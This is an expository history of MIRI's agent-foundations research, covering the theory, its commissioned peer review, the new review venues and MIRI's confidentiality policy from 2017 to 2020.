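4. So if P is provable, P is true. The agent's formal system can verify this from the two programs.
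5. By Löb's theorem, P is provable.
6. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

The proof is valid. The agent concludes that the $10 bill would be worth nothing to it, which is only vacuously true, because the agent is not going to take that bill. Searching for longer doesn't help, because it only makes the agent more likely to find the proof.

The default action in this program leads the agent to take the $5, so a fairer agent could instead act on the first proof it finds about both bills. If it checks short proofs first, it takes the $10, because the proof that gives the bills their real values is very short. But if you replace the world with a much more complicated program that does the same thing, that proof gets longer while the misleading one hardly does, so the agent may find the misleading one first.

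People often suggest that a real machine would never be certain of its own action. Demski and Garrabrant answer with an agent that almost always goes left and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It expects going right to turn out badly because it would be malfunctioning. If that is why it goes left, it has made much the same mistake.

You could also force the agent to try each action occasionally, at moments it can't predict, so that it learns what each one leads to. This works in many cases, but it can teach the wrong lesson when others can predict the agent's normal behaviour. Suppose you are applying for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read your source code. A single random theft might go unpunished because the interviewer couldn't have predicted it, but if you normally stole, you wouldn't get the job.

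Humans have no trouble taking the $10, and Demski and Garrabrant don't expect real AI systems to make this mistake. They use the example to show that nobody can precisely define "what would happen if I did that" for an agent that is part of the world. Functional decision theory already had the same problem with its counterpossibles.

### Reflective oracles and the grain of truth

A Bayesian reasoner's best guarantees depend on "realizability", the assumption that the true world is among its initial hypotheses. Some guarantees hold without it. If a hypothesis starts with a weight of 1/1,024, the reasoner's predictions will never do worse than that hypothesis by more than 10 bits in total, even if the hypothesis is false. But without realizability, the reasoner's probabilities may keep swinging back and forth, and the known proofs that AIXI *acts* well all assume realizability.

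In game theory, the assumption can be contradictory as well as unrealistic. Suppose two people play rock-paper-scissors and each can predict the other perfectly. If you predict rock, you play paper, but then your opponent predicts paper and plays scissors, and so on. The usual remedy is a Nash equilibrium, in which each player chooses each move with probability 1/3 and neither can gain by changing. This describes players who already know how the others will play, but doesn't explain how they could learn it.

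In 1993 the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who learn, and who start by giving some positive probability to each other's actual strategies, a condition they called a grain of truth. This condition is hard to meet when players consider a wide range of opponents. If each player considers every computable strategy, the best response may be uncomputable, as AIXI is, and then neither player considers the strategy the other is actually using.

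Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano found a way round this in 2015 with reflective oracles. An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can. Given a program and a fraction p, this one reports whether the program outputs 1 with probability greater than p. The program may consult the same oracle, which normally leads to a contradiction. For example, a program could query the oracle about whether it outputs 1 with probability greater than ½, then output 1 only if the answer is no. A reflective oracle answers such a question yes or no with equal probability. The program then outputs 1 with probability exactly ½, and in that borderline case either answer is allowed. Christiano's 2013 draft on truth had used much the same trick, with a tiny uncertainty in place of the random answers.

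Players can now consider every strategy that a program with access to the oracle could follow. The best response to beliefs about those strategies is itself such a program, so each player's hypotheses include the other players' strategies. Jan Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein presented this solution in 2016 at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence.

This result needed people from several places. Leike was completing a doctorate at the Australian National University that included the main results on when AIXI acts well. Christiano and Fallenstein had already discussed the 2013 draft in LessWrong's comments. The solution still describes agents that have unlimited computing power and know every consequence of their beliefs, so it doesn't apply to Emmy. Logical inductors deal with that limitation, but they are a theory of belief, not of choice.

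### Cartesian frames

In 2020 Garrabrant proposed a way to describe an agent without fixing once and for all where it ends and its environment begins. A Cartesian frame consists of a set A of ways the agent could be, a set E of ways the environment could be, and a function that gives a possible world for each pair. You can write it as a table. In the example from Garrabrant (2020), in *Cartesian Frames*, the agent chooses a row and the environment chooses a column:

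| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Umbrella | umbrella in the rain | umbrella in the sun |
| No umbrella | no umbrella in the rain | no umbrella in the sun |

Let S be a set of worlds, such as those in which the agent has an umbrella. The agent *controls* S if one row lies entirely inside S and another lies entirely outside it. This agent therefore controls whether it has an umbrella, but not whether it rains.

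The agent *observes* S if, for any two rows, it also has a row that matches the first in worlds inside S and the second in worlds outside S. The agent in the table can't observe rain, because it has no row for "umbrella only if it rains". If you add that row and another for "umbrella only if it's sunny", it can observe rain. If you add a third column in which a meteor destroys the Earth before the agent is born, the agent no longer controls anything, since it can't prevent the meteor. It can still ensure that it has an umbrella if no meteor strikes.

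Garrabrant proved in *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* that an agent can't observe anything it controls, as long as at least one environment is possible. If an agent controls a set of possible worlds S, it has one option that always puts the world in S and another that always keeps it out. If it also observed S, it would have an option that acts like the second when the world is in S and like the first when it isn't. Any world resulting from that option would have to be both in S and not in S. So an agent that controls whether it takes the $5 can't also base its choice on whether it takes the $5.

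This avoids the five-and-ten problem without solving it. Rohin Shah, who worked at DeepMind and summarised the theory in his Alignment Newsletter, pointed out that it takes free choice as its starting point, so you can't apply it directly to deterministic physical laws. It describes choice from the agent's point of view, and you can use it once you've decided to treat some part of the world as an agent. It doesn't explain how a machine made of physical parts could work out the consequences of actions it won't take.

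A reader outside MIRI, Ramana Kumar, found a mistake in a later post, Garrabrant (2020), in *Controllables and Observables, Revisited*. Garrabrant had claimed that an agent who can choose which of two games to play controls only what it could control in one game or the other. Kumar posted these two games in the comments, with possible outcomes x and y:

| | First game, column 1 | First game, column 2 | Second game, column 1 | Second game, column 2 |
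|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | y | x | x | y |
| Row 2 | x | x | y | y |

In the first game, the agent can guarantee x by choosing row 2 but cannot guarantee y. In the second game, it can guarantee y but not x. It therefore controls nothing in either game, but if it can choose the game, it can guarantee either outcome. Garrabrant thanked Kumar, deleted the claim and blamed the danger of "Trivial" proofs. Kumar later formalised the theory in HOL, a system for computer-checked mathematics.

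Cartesian frames are what mathematicians call Chu spaces, so the underlying mathematics was not new. Garrabrant contributed the interpretation and the accompanying questions. Daniel Herrmann and Josiah Lopez-Wild then rewrote the material for philosophers as *Cartesian Frames* (2021), which connects it with decision theory and formal epistemology.

### Factored sets and infra-Bayesianism

In *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets*, Garrabrant (2021) asked how to tell what comes before what. The usual method, developed by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, infers a causal graph from statistics about variables that someone has to choose beforehand. Garrabrant instead starts from a set of possible worlds and considers every way of giving it coordinates. For example, "small or large" and "even or odd" can be coordinates for the set {0, 1, 2, 3}, because together they pick out one member.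 A variable's history is the smallest set of coordinates that determines it, and one variable comes before another if its history is part of the other's. If two coin tosses are the coordinates, each toss comes before "the coins match", which depends on both. The method also allows variables that are exact functions of others, such as the temperature of a gas, which is a function of its particles' energies. Causal graphs generally handle such variables badly.

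This work later attracted academic co-authors. Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues (2024), in *Factored space models*, generalised a central theorem about causal graphs to such variables. Two of the six authors, Leon Lang in Amsterdam and Holger Dell in Frankfurt and Copenhagen, listed only university affiliations. People had already discussed the theory at a public talk. With the transcript of *Finite Factored Sets*, MIRI's researchers published the audience's running comments, including Kumar's remark that he was formalising the theory too.

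Infra-Bayesianism, by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, is meant for an agent whose hypotheses may not include the true world. An ordinary hypothesis gives a probability to everything the agent might see. In infra-Bayesianism, a hypothesis can be a set of probability distributions, and the agent chooses the policy that does best in the worst case the set allows. Suppose every second bit in a stream is 0 and the rest follow a pattern too complicated to model. The agent can learn "every second bit is 0, and the others could be anything", and rely on the part it understands. Kosoy, who had defended logical induction on the researchers' forum, saw this as a way to apply learning theory to problems that had seemed incompatible with it. MIRI (2020) considered infra-Bayesianism and Cartesian frames its most interesting public work of the year. The same post reported that MIRI's main private project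 had largely failed.

### Problems without a test

A reader of the first post, *Embedded Agents*, asked how much of AI safety the subject covered and what the other large parts were. Garrabrant replied that its problems were mostly those of MIRI's old agenda, repackaged around a single mystery. Of the other parts, he wrote, "That is what I am trying to figure out." He compared agent foundations to science and most other safety research to engineering. Engineers start from a plan and fix what is wrong with it, whereas he wanted to keep adding to what people understood until the problem looked easier.

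That makes it hard to tell whether the research is getting anywhere. A critic on LessWrong later argued that theories of idealised agents lack reliable feedback. Physicists can run experiments to find out which of their elegant theories are wrong, but agent-foundations researchers have no similar way to learn that a piece of mathematics will never be useful. Someone replied that this is true of all mathematics, which is only as useful as its models are accurate. The reply is correct, but it doesn't explain how to find out whether these models are accurate. A reading group in Cambridge that discussed the posts told its members that some people considered the subject key to AI safety and others "not so important".

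MIRI's *Embedded Curiosities* (2018), the last post in the series, had tried to head off this kind of criticism by saying that it didn't envision a future AI failing because it was "too Bayesian", and that it mostly wasn't trying to connect each puzzle to a particular failure. It argued that existing concepts of agency stop working when applied to an agent inside its world, and that people who build powerful systems with confused concepts are in a bad position. On this view, stating a confusion precisely is already progress. MIRI made a similar case for new frameworks in 2020, writing that research often stalls because people have no simple formalism in which to test their intuitions.

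The defence is convincing for the problems that Demski and Garrabrant stated most exactly. Anyone with a new theory of counterfactuals can check whether it gets an agent to take the $10. The grain of truth problem was exact enough that Leike and his co-authors could prove they had solved it. But other problems on the list have no such test. One is the "ontological crisis", in which an agent discovers that its goals refer to things that don't exist in its improved model of the world. Demski and Garrabrant explain why this is puzzling, but not what would count as a solution.

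### Academic work in 2025

Reflective oracles have the clearest academic following. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) examines what goes wrong when AIXI is modified directly to fit into its own environment. It cites both papers on reflective oracles and calls the approach "excellent (and perhaps underappreciated)", mainly because Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein showed that a program can approximate one of these oracles with guesses that eventually settle on the right answers. A version of AIXI that uses this approximation could therefore run on a computer and improve its choices the longer it ran. The paper also describes such direct modifications of AIXI as seriously neglected, nearly seven years after Demski and Garrabrant used AIXI to introduce the problem.

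*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) builds on the same work to study several learning agents at once. Each agent models the whole universe, including agents like itself, so the grain of truth problem returns. The paper cites Fallenstein and her co-authors, defines a new oracle for these agents, and proves that it exists. The oracle has to answer questions about universes whose inhabitants consult it.

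A third paper, *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025), comes close to Cartesian frames. Abel, Barreto and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, argue that whether a system counts as an agent depends on the frame of reference from which you judge it. Garrabrant had likewise treated the boundary between agent and environment as a choice of description, but he wanted to work out what an agent's options are once you have drawn the boundary. Abel and colleagues ask whether the system is an agent at all and draw out the consequences for reinforcement learning. The similarity alone doesn't show that they got the idea from him.

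## Formal peer review: the 2016 commissioned reviews and the venues set up since 2024

In 2016 the Open Philanthropy Project, a joint initiative of the foundation Good Ventures and the charity evaluator GiveWell, had to decide how much money to give MIRI. It found MIRI's research unusually hard to judge, partly because the work often fell outside any one academic field, so it asked experts to review some of the research in detail. Their reports are probably the fullest public record of what academic computer scientists thought of agent foundations.

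### Five results and twelve reviewers

MIRI submitted five results from the previous 18 months: three finished papers, a draft by Vanessa Kosoy, and logical induction, which nobody had written up yet. MIRI considered logical induction more impressive than its older work. But while Open Philanthropy was looking for outside reviewers, MIRI asked it to keep logical induction confidential, so the result got no outside review. Only Paul Christiano, one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers, and Daniel Dewey, a programme officer, assessed it.

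Seven computer science professors and a graduate student served as external reviewers of the written work. Open Philanthropy asked them whether the reasoning was sound, what was new, how long someone else would need to get similar results, and how much it added to the understanding of reasoning with limited powers of deduction. Four advisers (Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Chris Olah and Dario Amodei) also judged whether the research was likely to make AI safer, and two of them read each paper. Dewey spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda as a whole.

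Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) contains nine reviews of the finished papers, five by outside reviewers and four by advisers. Soares (2016) answered them point by point in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, which includes the forecasts he had made before the reviews began.

| Paper | Soares's forecast for outside reviews (bad / middling / good) | What the outside reviewers thought |
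|---|---|---|
| *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* | 25% / 65% / 10% | An important step that few people could have taken |
| *Inductive Coherence* | 20% / 60% / 20% | Apparently correct, but not very interesting |
| *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* | 35% / 57% / 8% | Faults in the main proof, and little significance |

Soares was roughly right about the second paper but had not expected the first to do so well. He had written that he would be "quite surprised" if the reviewers found serious technical flaws in any of the papers.

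### A flaw in a public proof

The first paper, by Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, deals with the Löbian obstacle inside the proof-checking system HOL. If HOL can prove a statement by assuming that n extremely large infinite sets exist, their program proves that the statement is true provided n + 1 such sets exist. Each layer of trust requires one more assumption, much as each agent in a chain of successors needs a stronger system than the next. The outside reviewer estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately. Nobody had yet tried the method on a program that updates itself, and the reviewer warned that it might fail at that scale. Soares agreed, and reported that Kumar's follow-up project was going slowly.

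*Asymptotic Convergence* is about predicting the results of computations that take longer and longer to finish. A learner has to work out which forecaster in a panel to follow, but it finds out late whether their predictions were right. If the nth result takes 2ⁿ steps to arrive, only 19 results have arrived after a million steps, and no method can reliably pick the best forecaster from so little evidence. Scott Garrabrant, Soares and Jessica Taylor therefore assumed that one forecaster already makes the best possible predictions, and proved that their algorithm eventually matches it.

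One reviewer found several problems in this proof. The worst was that it applied an inequality that holds for a number fixed in advance to a number that depended on the random outcomes. The difference matters because ten tosses of a fair coin chosen in advance will rarely all be heads, but if you search a long record of tosses, you can easily find ten heads in a row. The reviewer thought that the proof could be repaired with considerable effort. Soares conceded that the proof was "a bit lax", but his reply did not discuss the inequality separately. Taylor posted clarifications of two other steps that the reviewer had questioned, and MIRI updated the preprint.

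MIRI had announced the paper on its blog in April, so anyone could have found these problems, but it was a specialist whom Open Philanthropy had asked to check the proof who reported them. Forum readers had found similar errors in the 2013 draft on truth, though that draft attracted far more attention. A technical paper on an unfashionable problem may have no careful readers unless somebody recruits them.

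The same reviewer also knew the literature better than the authors, who had wrongly described one earlier result as needing a limit on the delays and had missed another that worked without one. But when the reviewer asked why they hadn't simply used a standard method that gives more weight to forecasters with better records, Soares replied that the paper contained an example designed to make that method fail. In the example, a fair coin settles a whole run of outcomes at once, and the learner sees none of them until the run is over. If the coin lands heads, the standard method then gives too much weight to the forecaster who always predicts heads.

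Two reviewers disagreed about how hard the result was. One thought an expert would need a couple of weeks to reproduce it and a month or two to write it up correctly. The other thought any competent graduate student could derive it in a day or two.

### Correct theorems about the wrong thing?

The complaints about *Inductive Coherence* were mostly about its purpose. No program can compute coherent probabilities for all mathematical statements, so the paper describes one whose answers approach coherent probabilities and satisfy extra conditions along the way. The first reviewer thought the theorems seemed correct but saw no reason why these were the right conditions. The program is also extremely slow, and someone who has to act on an early answer can't tell how close it is to the final one. Forum commenters later raised the same objection to logical induction. After glancing at two or three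 other MIRI papers, the reviewer added, "These are smart guys, but they have no real computer science sensibilities."

The second reviewer wanted natural examples in which the new method gives sensible probabilities and older ones do not. Soares agreed that the paper lacked them and offered one. Peano arithmetic has infinitely many axioms, and some earlier methods treat the truth of each as independent of the others. Even if each axiom has a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is zero, so a reasoner can't suppose that they are all true and work out what follows. Soares also counted a very slow program as progress, because the existing ideal methods can't run on any computer.

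An adviser questioned the paper's relevance to safety, arguing that a system can miss many patterns and still be safe if it knows how uncertain it is. A system whose beliefs only *eventually* become coherent could be wrongly certain in the meantime. The adviser preferred work like double Q-learning, which corrects a popular learning algorithm's tendency to overestimate how good its situation is. Soares did not object to such work but expected other researchers to do it without MIRI. Soares thought the real disagreement was that he was more pessimistic than the advisers about making advanced AI safe without a principled understanding of how it reasons, and more hopeful that basic research could change which kind of AI people build first.

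Soares valued the two papers on uncertainty as a pair, without claiming that either was important alone, because the simplest way to learn statistical patterns in mathematics seemed incompatible with the simplest way to respect logic. His colleagues' attempts to do both had led to logical induction, which the outside reviewers hadn't seen.

Before the reviews began, Yudkowsky had written that he expected useful safety techniques to have such simple cores that a reviewer would think, "Oh I could have thought of that." He wrote that MIRI's researchers were still flailing around where their solutions looked difficult. If that is right, asking how long a graduate student would need is a poor way to measure progress, but outsiders then have little to go on. A commenter in the Effective Altruism Forum thread *Is the logical induction result going to be published/presented at a conference?* complained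 that MIRI could not justify a budget of $2 million a year by assuring people that experts would be persuaded if they had more time. The commenter added that the people blogging about logical induction were already close to MIRI.

### What the funder did

Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made fairly limited progress on its agenda, and tentatively concluded that the agenda had little potential to reduce AI risk compared with other research Open Philanthropy might fund. Its advisers strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy compared all the work it had reviewed to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years.

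Open Philanthropy still gave MIRI $500,000. It had considered giving $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more researchers. It made the smaller grant because it doubted its own assessment, which few people were qualified to make, and because it credited MIRI with early work explaining why AI systems might not share human values. MIRI (2016) told its supporters that the reviews were "generally negative" and called the criticisms reasonable.

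A year later, Open Philanthropy changed its mind about the size of the grant because of one review. A machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation had read the logical induction work and was very positive about it. Open Philanthropy had never before found anyone of that standing so enthusiastic about MIRI's technical research. Its advisers' opinions still left it sceptical on balance, but it now saw a much stronger case that the research had some chance of being extremely valuable. It also worried less that a large grant would look like an endorsement, because it had by then made several others in the field. It granted MIRI $3.75 million over three years in October 2017 and a further $2,652,500 over two years in February 2019.

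The single favourable review is weak evidence that the research was worthwhile, and Open Philanthropy treated it that way. It is better evidence of how confidentiality affected the reviews. The outside reviewers had to judge MIRI's research without logical induction, the result that best explained why the rest of it mattered. Logical induction existed when Open Philanthropy made its first decision, but the funder wanted a written version before giving it much weight. Secrecy was only part of the problem, since an outside reviewer would have had no paper to read.

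### Nine papers from a conference in Berkeley

The field still had no regular way to get reviews like these. ILIAD, a conference on mathematical approaches to AI alignment, tried to provide one. About 120 people attended its first meeting in Berkeley, from 28 August to 3 September 2024, and the organisers invited papers for a volume of proceedings. The following April, *Proceedings of ILIAD* (Gietelink Oldenziel and Riedel, 2025) announced the resulting nine workshop papers.

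The organisers reported that publication took more than eight months, which they called "silly". Everyone who submitted a paper had to review two others, assigned at random, so many people reviewed work outside their expertise. The organisers had little experience of reviewing and found it hard to keep a consistent standard. Their main worry had been getting too few submissions, but they received enough and thought the overall quality was good.

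Gietelink Oldenziel and Riedel wanted to combine the strengths of journals and forums. A journal can make an expert read a neglected paper closely. On a forum, the people most interested in a paper can respond within hours. For the second issue they planned to:

- post submissions publicly during review and let anyone send the editor an unsolicited review;
- keep the discussion between authors and reviewers private, so that people would be honest;
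- pay $200 for a useful review and $400 for an excellent one, whether or not it was favourable;
- pay a reviewer another $100 to write a second abstract explaining the paper's strengths and weaknesses.

They aimed to finish within two months. They had no staff to moderate public comments, so they left discussion to LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. When a reader asked for links from each paper to its forum discussion, Riedel said authors might get that option.

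The second issue accompanied ODYSSEY, the August 2025 conference, and ILIAD planned to offer authors of provisionally accepted papers a featured talk. Reviewers sent their first reports promptly but were slower to answer authors after the conference. Reviews cost about $850 a paper, which covered an average of two and a half reviews and one abstract. The organisers had feared arguments over the wording of the reviewer abstracts, but there were very few. These details come from the Alignment Journal, a new journal that Riedel helped to found. Its managing editors have drawn on the experiment.

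One ODYSSEY paper continues Abram Demski's work on when updateless decision theory (UDT) trusts itself. He proves that in certain decision problems, an agent that expects to follow its own advice never strictly prefers to modify itself, and he gives conditions under which that expectation is justified. The philosopher Daniel Herrmann, who had earlier helped rewrite Cartesian frames for philosophers, signed the reviewer abstract. He recommends the paper to people interested in UDT or in how to evaluate decision theories, but warns that the assumptions are strong and the proofs may seem anticlimactic. He also points out that Demski treats agents that see different things as separate agents, even when only one of them will exist. This suits UDT but makes the framework less useful for comparing UDT with its rivals. Wolfgang Schwarz's referee report on functional decision theory, by contrast,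 reached readers only because he published it on his own blog.

### Conferences and a journal in 2026

Two conferences planned for 2026 show how small the core of the field still is. Iliad announced Agent Foundations 2026, the third in a series, for 2–6 March at Carnegie Mellon University, with about 35 people, the same number of researchers as MIRI's workshops drew in 2013. The third ILIAD conference, in Berkeley on 3–7 August, was planned for 150 to 200 people, but its programme also covered much theory outside agent foundations, such as the mathematics of how neural networks learn.

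The Alignment Journal began its review process in 2026 by inviting selected papers, and planned to open submissions to everyone in October. By then it had a board of eight senior editors, including Kosoy, and seven advisers, including Christiano. Its listed topics include agent foundations and decision theory. It asks for claims that would still matter if any particular AI model or benchmark disappeared, and it welcomes refutations and failed attempts to formalise an idea. Authors must post a preprint before they submit, so review does not delay open circulation.

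Its proposed payments are much higher than ODYSSEY's. In one version, a reviewer gets a base fee of $100 plus $20 a page, doubled for an excellent review, plus $100 for each week the review arrives before the four-week deadline and $300 for the reviewer abstract. An adequate review of a 20-page paper, delivered a week early, would earn $600. An excellent one, delivered two weeks early with the abstract, would earn $1,500. The managing editors thought an average of about $3,000 a paper would be reasonable, given that a typical American research paper costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce. They also noted that reviewers might quarrel over what counts as excellent, and that many government employees and foreign students can't accept the money.

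Theorists who want a philosophical audience can also submit to the *Journal of Mathematical Philosophy*, which LMU Munich launched in August 2026. It covers decision theory and philosophical logic and charges authors no fees (LMU Munich, 2026).

### What a proof checker can take over

Checking proofs is one of a referee's most tedious jobs, and a computer can do it if the author writes the mathematics as code. In a language such as Lean, the code contains the definitions, the theorem and the proof, and a program checks that every step follows from earlier ones. A reader who trusts the checker needs to read only the definitions and the theorem, which saves a lot of reading when the code is as long as the Lean code that Duclaux and colleagues produced on cooperating programs.

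It would matter even more if there were suddenly far more mathematics to check. If an AI system wrote 1,000 papers on agent foundations, they would need 2,500 reviews at ODYSSEY's average of two and a half per paper. A field of a few dozen theorists could not supply that many.

A machine checker would reject a sign error in a proof. It would also have rejected the step in *Asymptotic Convergence* that applied the inequality to a random number, and the false claim about choosing between games that Garrabrant had labelled "Trivial". For errors like these, machine checking is more reliable than an expert and much more reliable than depending on a careful outsider to happen to read the work.

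But if the sign error is in a definition, the checker will verify a theorem about the wrong object. The missing prime mark in the 2013 draft on truth caused a similar problem by making the main theorem true but trivial. A reader noticed this, but a checker would have accepted a proof of the theorem.

A definition can also be impossible to satisfy. If someone defines a "trustworthy" successor so strictly that no program qualifies, they can prove both that every trustworthy successor is safe and that every one is dangerous. Authors can guard against this by proving that at least one program meets the definition, but no proof can show that the definition captures what people want to know when they ask whether a successor deserves trust. For much of agent foundations, finding a definition that captures this is the main problem. Checking every theorem in *Inductive Coherence* with Lean would not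 have answered the reviewer's question about why anyone should care about those conditions.

Unlike a proof checker, AI reviewers can consider such questions, but so far they have been weaker on them. In describing its plans for AI, the Alignment Journal reports on a trial by the AAAI conference, which gave each of 22,977 submissions for its 2026 meeting one AI-written review, at less than $1 a paper. In a survey with 5,834 responses, participants rated these reviews above human ones on six of nine measures, with the largest advantage in finding technical errors. The most common complaint was poor judgment of a paper's novelty and significance. Almost half the reviewers said the AI had missed something that humans would catch, and only 13.8% said it had changed their evaluation.

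The Alignment Journal plans to use AI first to find mistakes that an editor can confirm by reading a paragraph or two, and to suggest reviewers from neighbouring fields. Human reviewers may also get an AI report on each paper, but only after submitting their own, so that it doesn't influence their first impression.

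## MIRI's unpublished research, 2017 to 2020

MIRI kept its largest project of 2017 to 2020 private, so outside reviewers could not check it. In November 2018 Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, announced that most of its research was now "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would stay inside MIRI unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a particular safety benefit. Axios reported in *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) that no other research organisation had yet given up the practice of openly publishing all its findings.

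The policy allowed exceptions. Soares later explained that if everyone on a project thought it should obviously be public, they could release it without much bureaucracy.

### What outsiders know about the research

The project grew out of ideas that Benja Fallenstein, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares had developed separately. Its most ambitious aim was to replace gradient descent, the method behind most modern AI, in which a computer makes a huge number of small adjustments to a network, each slightly reducing its errors. The finished network may work very well even though nobody understands how. Soares wanted a method that was as widely applicable, though not necessarily as fast, and that produced systems people could understand and direct.

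MIRI also wanted to find parts of thinking that a program could carry out transparently, and to test some difficult alignment problems in software. It wrote much of the code in Haskell, a language whose programs resemble mathematical definitions, and relied on type theory, the branch of logic behind Lean and similar proof checkers. Buck Shlegeris, who worked on the project, answered questions from the public in 2019 in *I'm Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA*, but said only that the project involved thinking about various kinds of mathematics and writing related programs.

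MIRI's new research differed from its earlier work on agent foundations, although Soares described it as the same kind of problem approached from a new angle. He said that anyone who found logical inductors uninteresting would probably find the new work uninteresting too. The new work needed engineers, while agent foundations had needed an unusual kind of mathematician. MIRI continued its agent-foundations research at the same time and kept most of that private as well.

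### Why MIRI stopped publishing

Soares called the purpose of all this research "deconfusion", meaning becoming able to think about a subject without constantly talking nonsense. As a ten-year-old, he had wondered what happens if you subtract infinity from both sides of "8 plus infinity equals infinity", a question that would also have confused the best mathematicians of 1700. By 20 he could think clearly about infinity because he had learned concepts that later mathematicians worked out. He wanted MIRI to find similar concepts for AI, and quickly, because he thought advanced AI was likely to cause a catastrophe and because the speed of recent progress alarmed many of his colleagues.

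Soares didn't think half-finished deconfusion was much use to anyone else. Machine learning researchers weren't using logical induction or functional decision theory, and people who had read MIRI's papers often misunderstood why he cared about the results. Explaining them better would have taken time away from research. But he also apologised for his own academic papers, which he said poorly described the confusion they were meant to clear up. The papers may therefore have caused some of the misunderstandings, which would make those misunderstandings weak evidence that readers had no use for the ideas.

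Soares also worried that MIRI's ideas might help people build more powerful AI. He contrasted interval arithmetic with probability theory. In interval arithmetic, a computer tracks a lower and an upper limit for each number. If a number lies between 4 and 9, for example, its square root lies between 2 and 3. This protects users from rounding errors but doesn't speed up any calculation, so an alignment theory of that kind would be safe to publish. Probability theory can't classify cat pictures on its own, but it was central to the discovery of machine learning. Soares couldn't tell in advance whether MIRI's ideas would be more like interval arithmetic or probability theory, so he favoured long delays before publishing.

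In a later LessWrong discussion of MIRI's confidentiality, a researcher put rough numbers on this worry for their own team's ideas. They guessed that the ideas had a 15% chance of being useful for building stronger AI, and that useful ideas would have a 15% chance of spreading if the team was careful, or 50% if it talked to many people without publishing. The overall risk was therefore about 2% in the first case and 7.5% in the second. If the team is unlikely to succeed, the harm from sharing could outweigh the good it does even at these levels of risk. But this calculation leaves out how much outside help would raise the chance of success, which is what people who favour open circulation care about most.

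Soares also gave a psychological reason for not publishing. He wrote that he and other researchers had been avoiding large areas of thought because an idea they found there might later prove dangerous. MIRI tried setting up retreats and rooms where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside without a long and irritating approval process. Researchers reported thinking more freely there and getting further in their brainstorming.

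Some outsiders found this convincing. Bensinger (2018) linked to the announcement on LessWrong in *On MIRI's new research directions*, and a reader commented that people in biosecurity bear a similar burden because they have to separate what they think about from what they discuss. Another reader quoted the mathematician Alexander Grothendieck, who believed that three years working alone after the Second World War had taught him to trust his own judgment.

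The researchers' reports are some evidence, but not strong evidence, that privacy helps people while they are thinking. The researchers knew what MIRI hoped to find, and MIRI wrote in 2020 that small retreats probably get much of their energy from being new and short. The reports are also not a reason to keep the results private afterwards. MIRI released the 2013 draft on truth even though its key step came from a closed workshop.

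### The costs MIRI expected

Soares listed five ways in which the policy would make MIRI's work harder:

- MIRI would find it harder to attract and evaluate new researchers.
- It would do less to speed up the work of researchers elsewhere.
- It would get fewer ideas and less feedback from visitors and outside researchers.
- Donors would find it harder to tell whether its work was worth supporting.
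- Keeping research private would take effort and have social costs.

He planned to offset some of the damage to recruitment, and he wasn't very worried about slowing down other researchers. He expected MIRI to suffer the other three drawbacks in full. MIRI therefore knew it was giving up most help of the kind it had received in 2013, when forum readers corrected the main theorem of the draft on truth.

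Recruitment seems to have held up. MIRI (2019) reported in *MIRI's 2019 Fundraiser* that it had added eight researchers in two years, against a goal of about ten, and that a ninth was about to start, which would bring the research team to 20. Most new staff came through workshops that lasted four and a half days. MIRI paid all participants' expenses and ran eight of these workshops in 2019.

Workshops can't reach everyone, however. A commenter under Bensinger's post pointed out that a young person who might join MIRI in five years would be preparing now by reading its work, and suggested that MIRI post even rough notes once it was confident they were safe. A student planning a dissertation on related problems thought it would be frustrating to rediscover what MIRI already knew. Someone else saw a benefit in separate teams. NASA sometimes has three teams write the same software independently,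 because they are unlikely to make the same mistake. It then runs all three versions and uses the majority result, but nobody outside MIRI could compare their results with its unpublished work.

The policy may also have cost MIRI money. MIRI's December 2019 fundraiser brought in $601,120, short of its $1 million goal and down from $947,000 in 2018 and $2.5 million in 2017. *Our 2019 Fundraiser Review* (2020) gave eight possible reasons, including a fall in the price of cryptocurrency and the policy itself. Several donors had said that they disagreed with the policy or could no longer judge MIRI's work. MIRI still received $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy in 2020, more than two thirds of the roughly $6.4 million in support it reported for the year.

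### Faraday's notebooks

Soares compared MIRI's research to the notebooks of Michael Faraday, who experimented on electricity and magnetism. In his telling, Faraday had an intuition that he could pass on only through hundreds of pages of laboratory notes and diagrams, which James Clerk Maxwell then read and expressed in three lines. Most scientists could safely skip Faraday's journal and wait for Maxwell's equations, so Faraday didn't need to promote the journal.

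Faraday, though, published his discoveries from 1831 in a long series of papers for the Royal Society, and he reprinted them in three volumes, *Experimental Researches in Electricity*, between 1839 and 1855. Maxwell wrote in the preface to his *Treatise on Electricity and Magnetism* (1873) that he had decided to read no mathematics on the subject until he had read the *Experimental Researches*. Faraday also kept a separate, private laboratory diary, which the Royal Institution did not publish until the 1930s.

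In the *Treatise*, Maxwell praised Faraday for publishing his unsuccessful experiments and crude ideas, which MIRI would have held back, along with his finished ones. He contrasted Faraday with André-Marie Ampère, who had presented a perfect proof of his law and removed every trace of how he had really found it.

Maxwell was 40 years younger than Faraday and had never worked in his laboratory. Maxwell needed help from strangers too. His 1865 theory had 20 equations, and Oliver Heaviside, a former telegraph operator who taught himself from Maxwell's *Treatise*, condensed them into the four that students learn today. Soares was right that a vague intuition can become far more useful once someone formalises it, and that most scientists can wait until then, but someone can formalise it only if they can read it. Under MIRI's policy, a future Maxwell would have had to join the institute or persuade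 it to share its work, though Soares did invite outsiders who cared about the same problems to get in touch.

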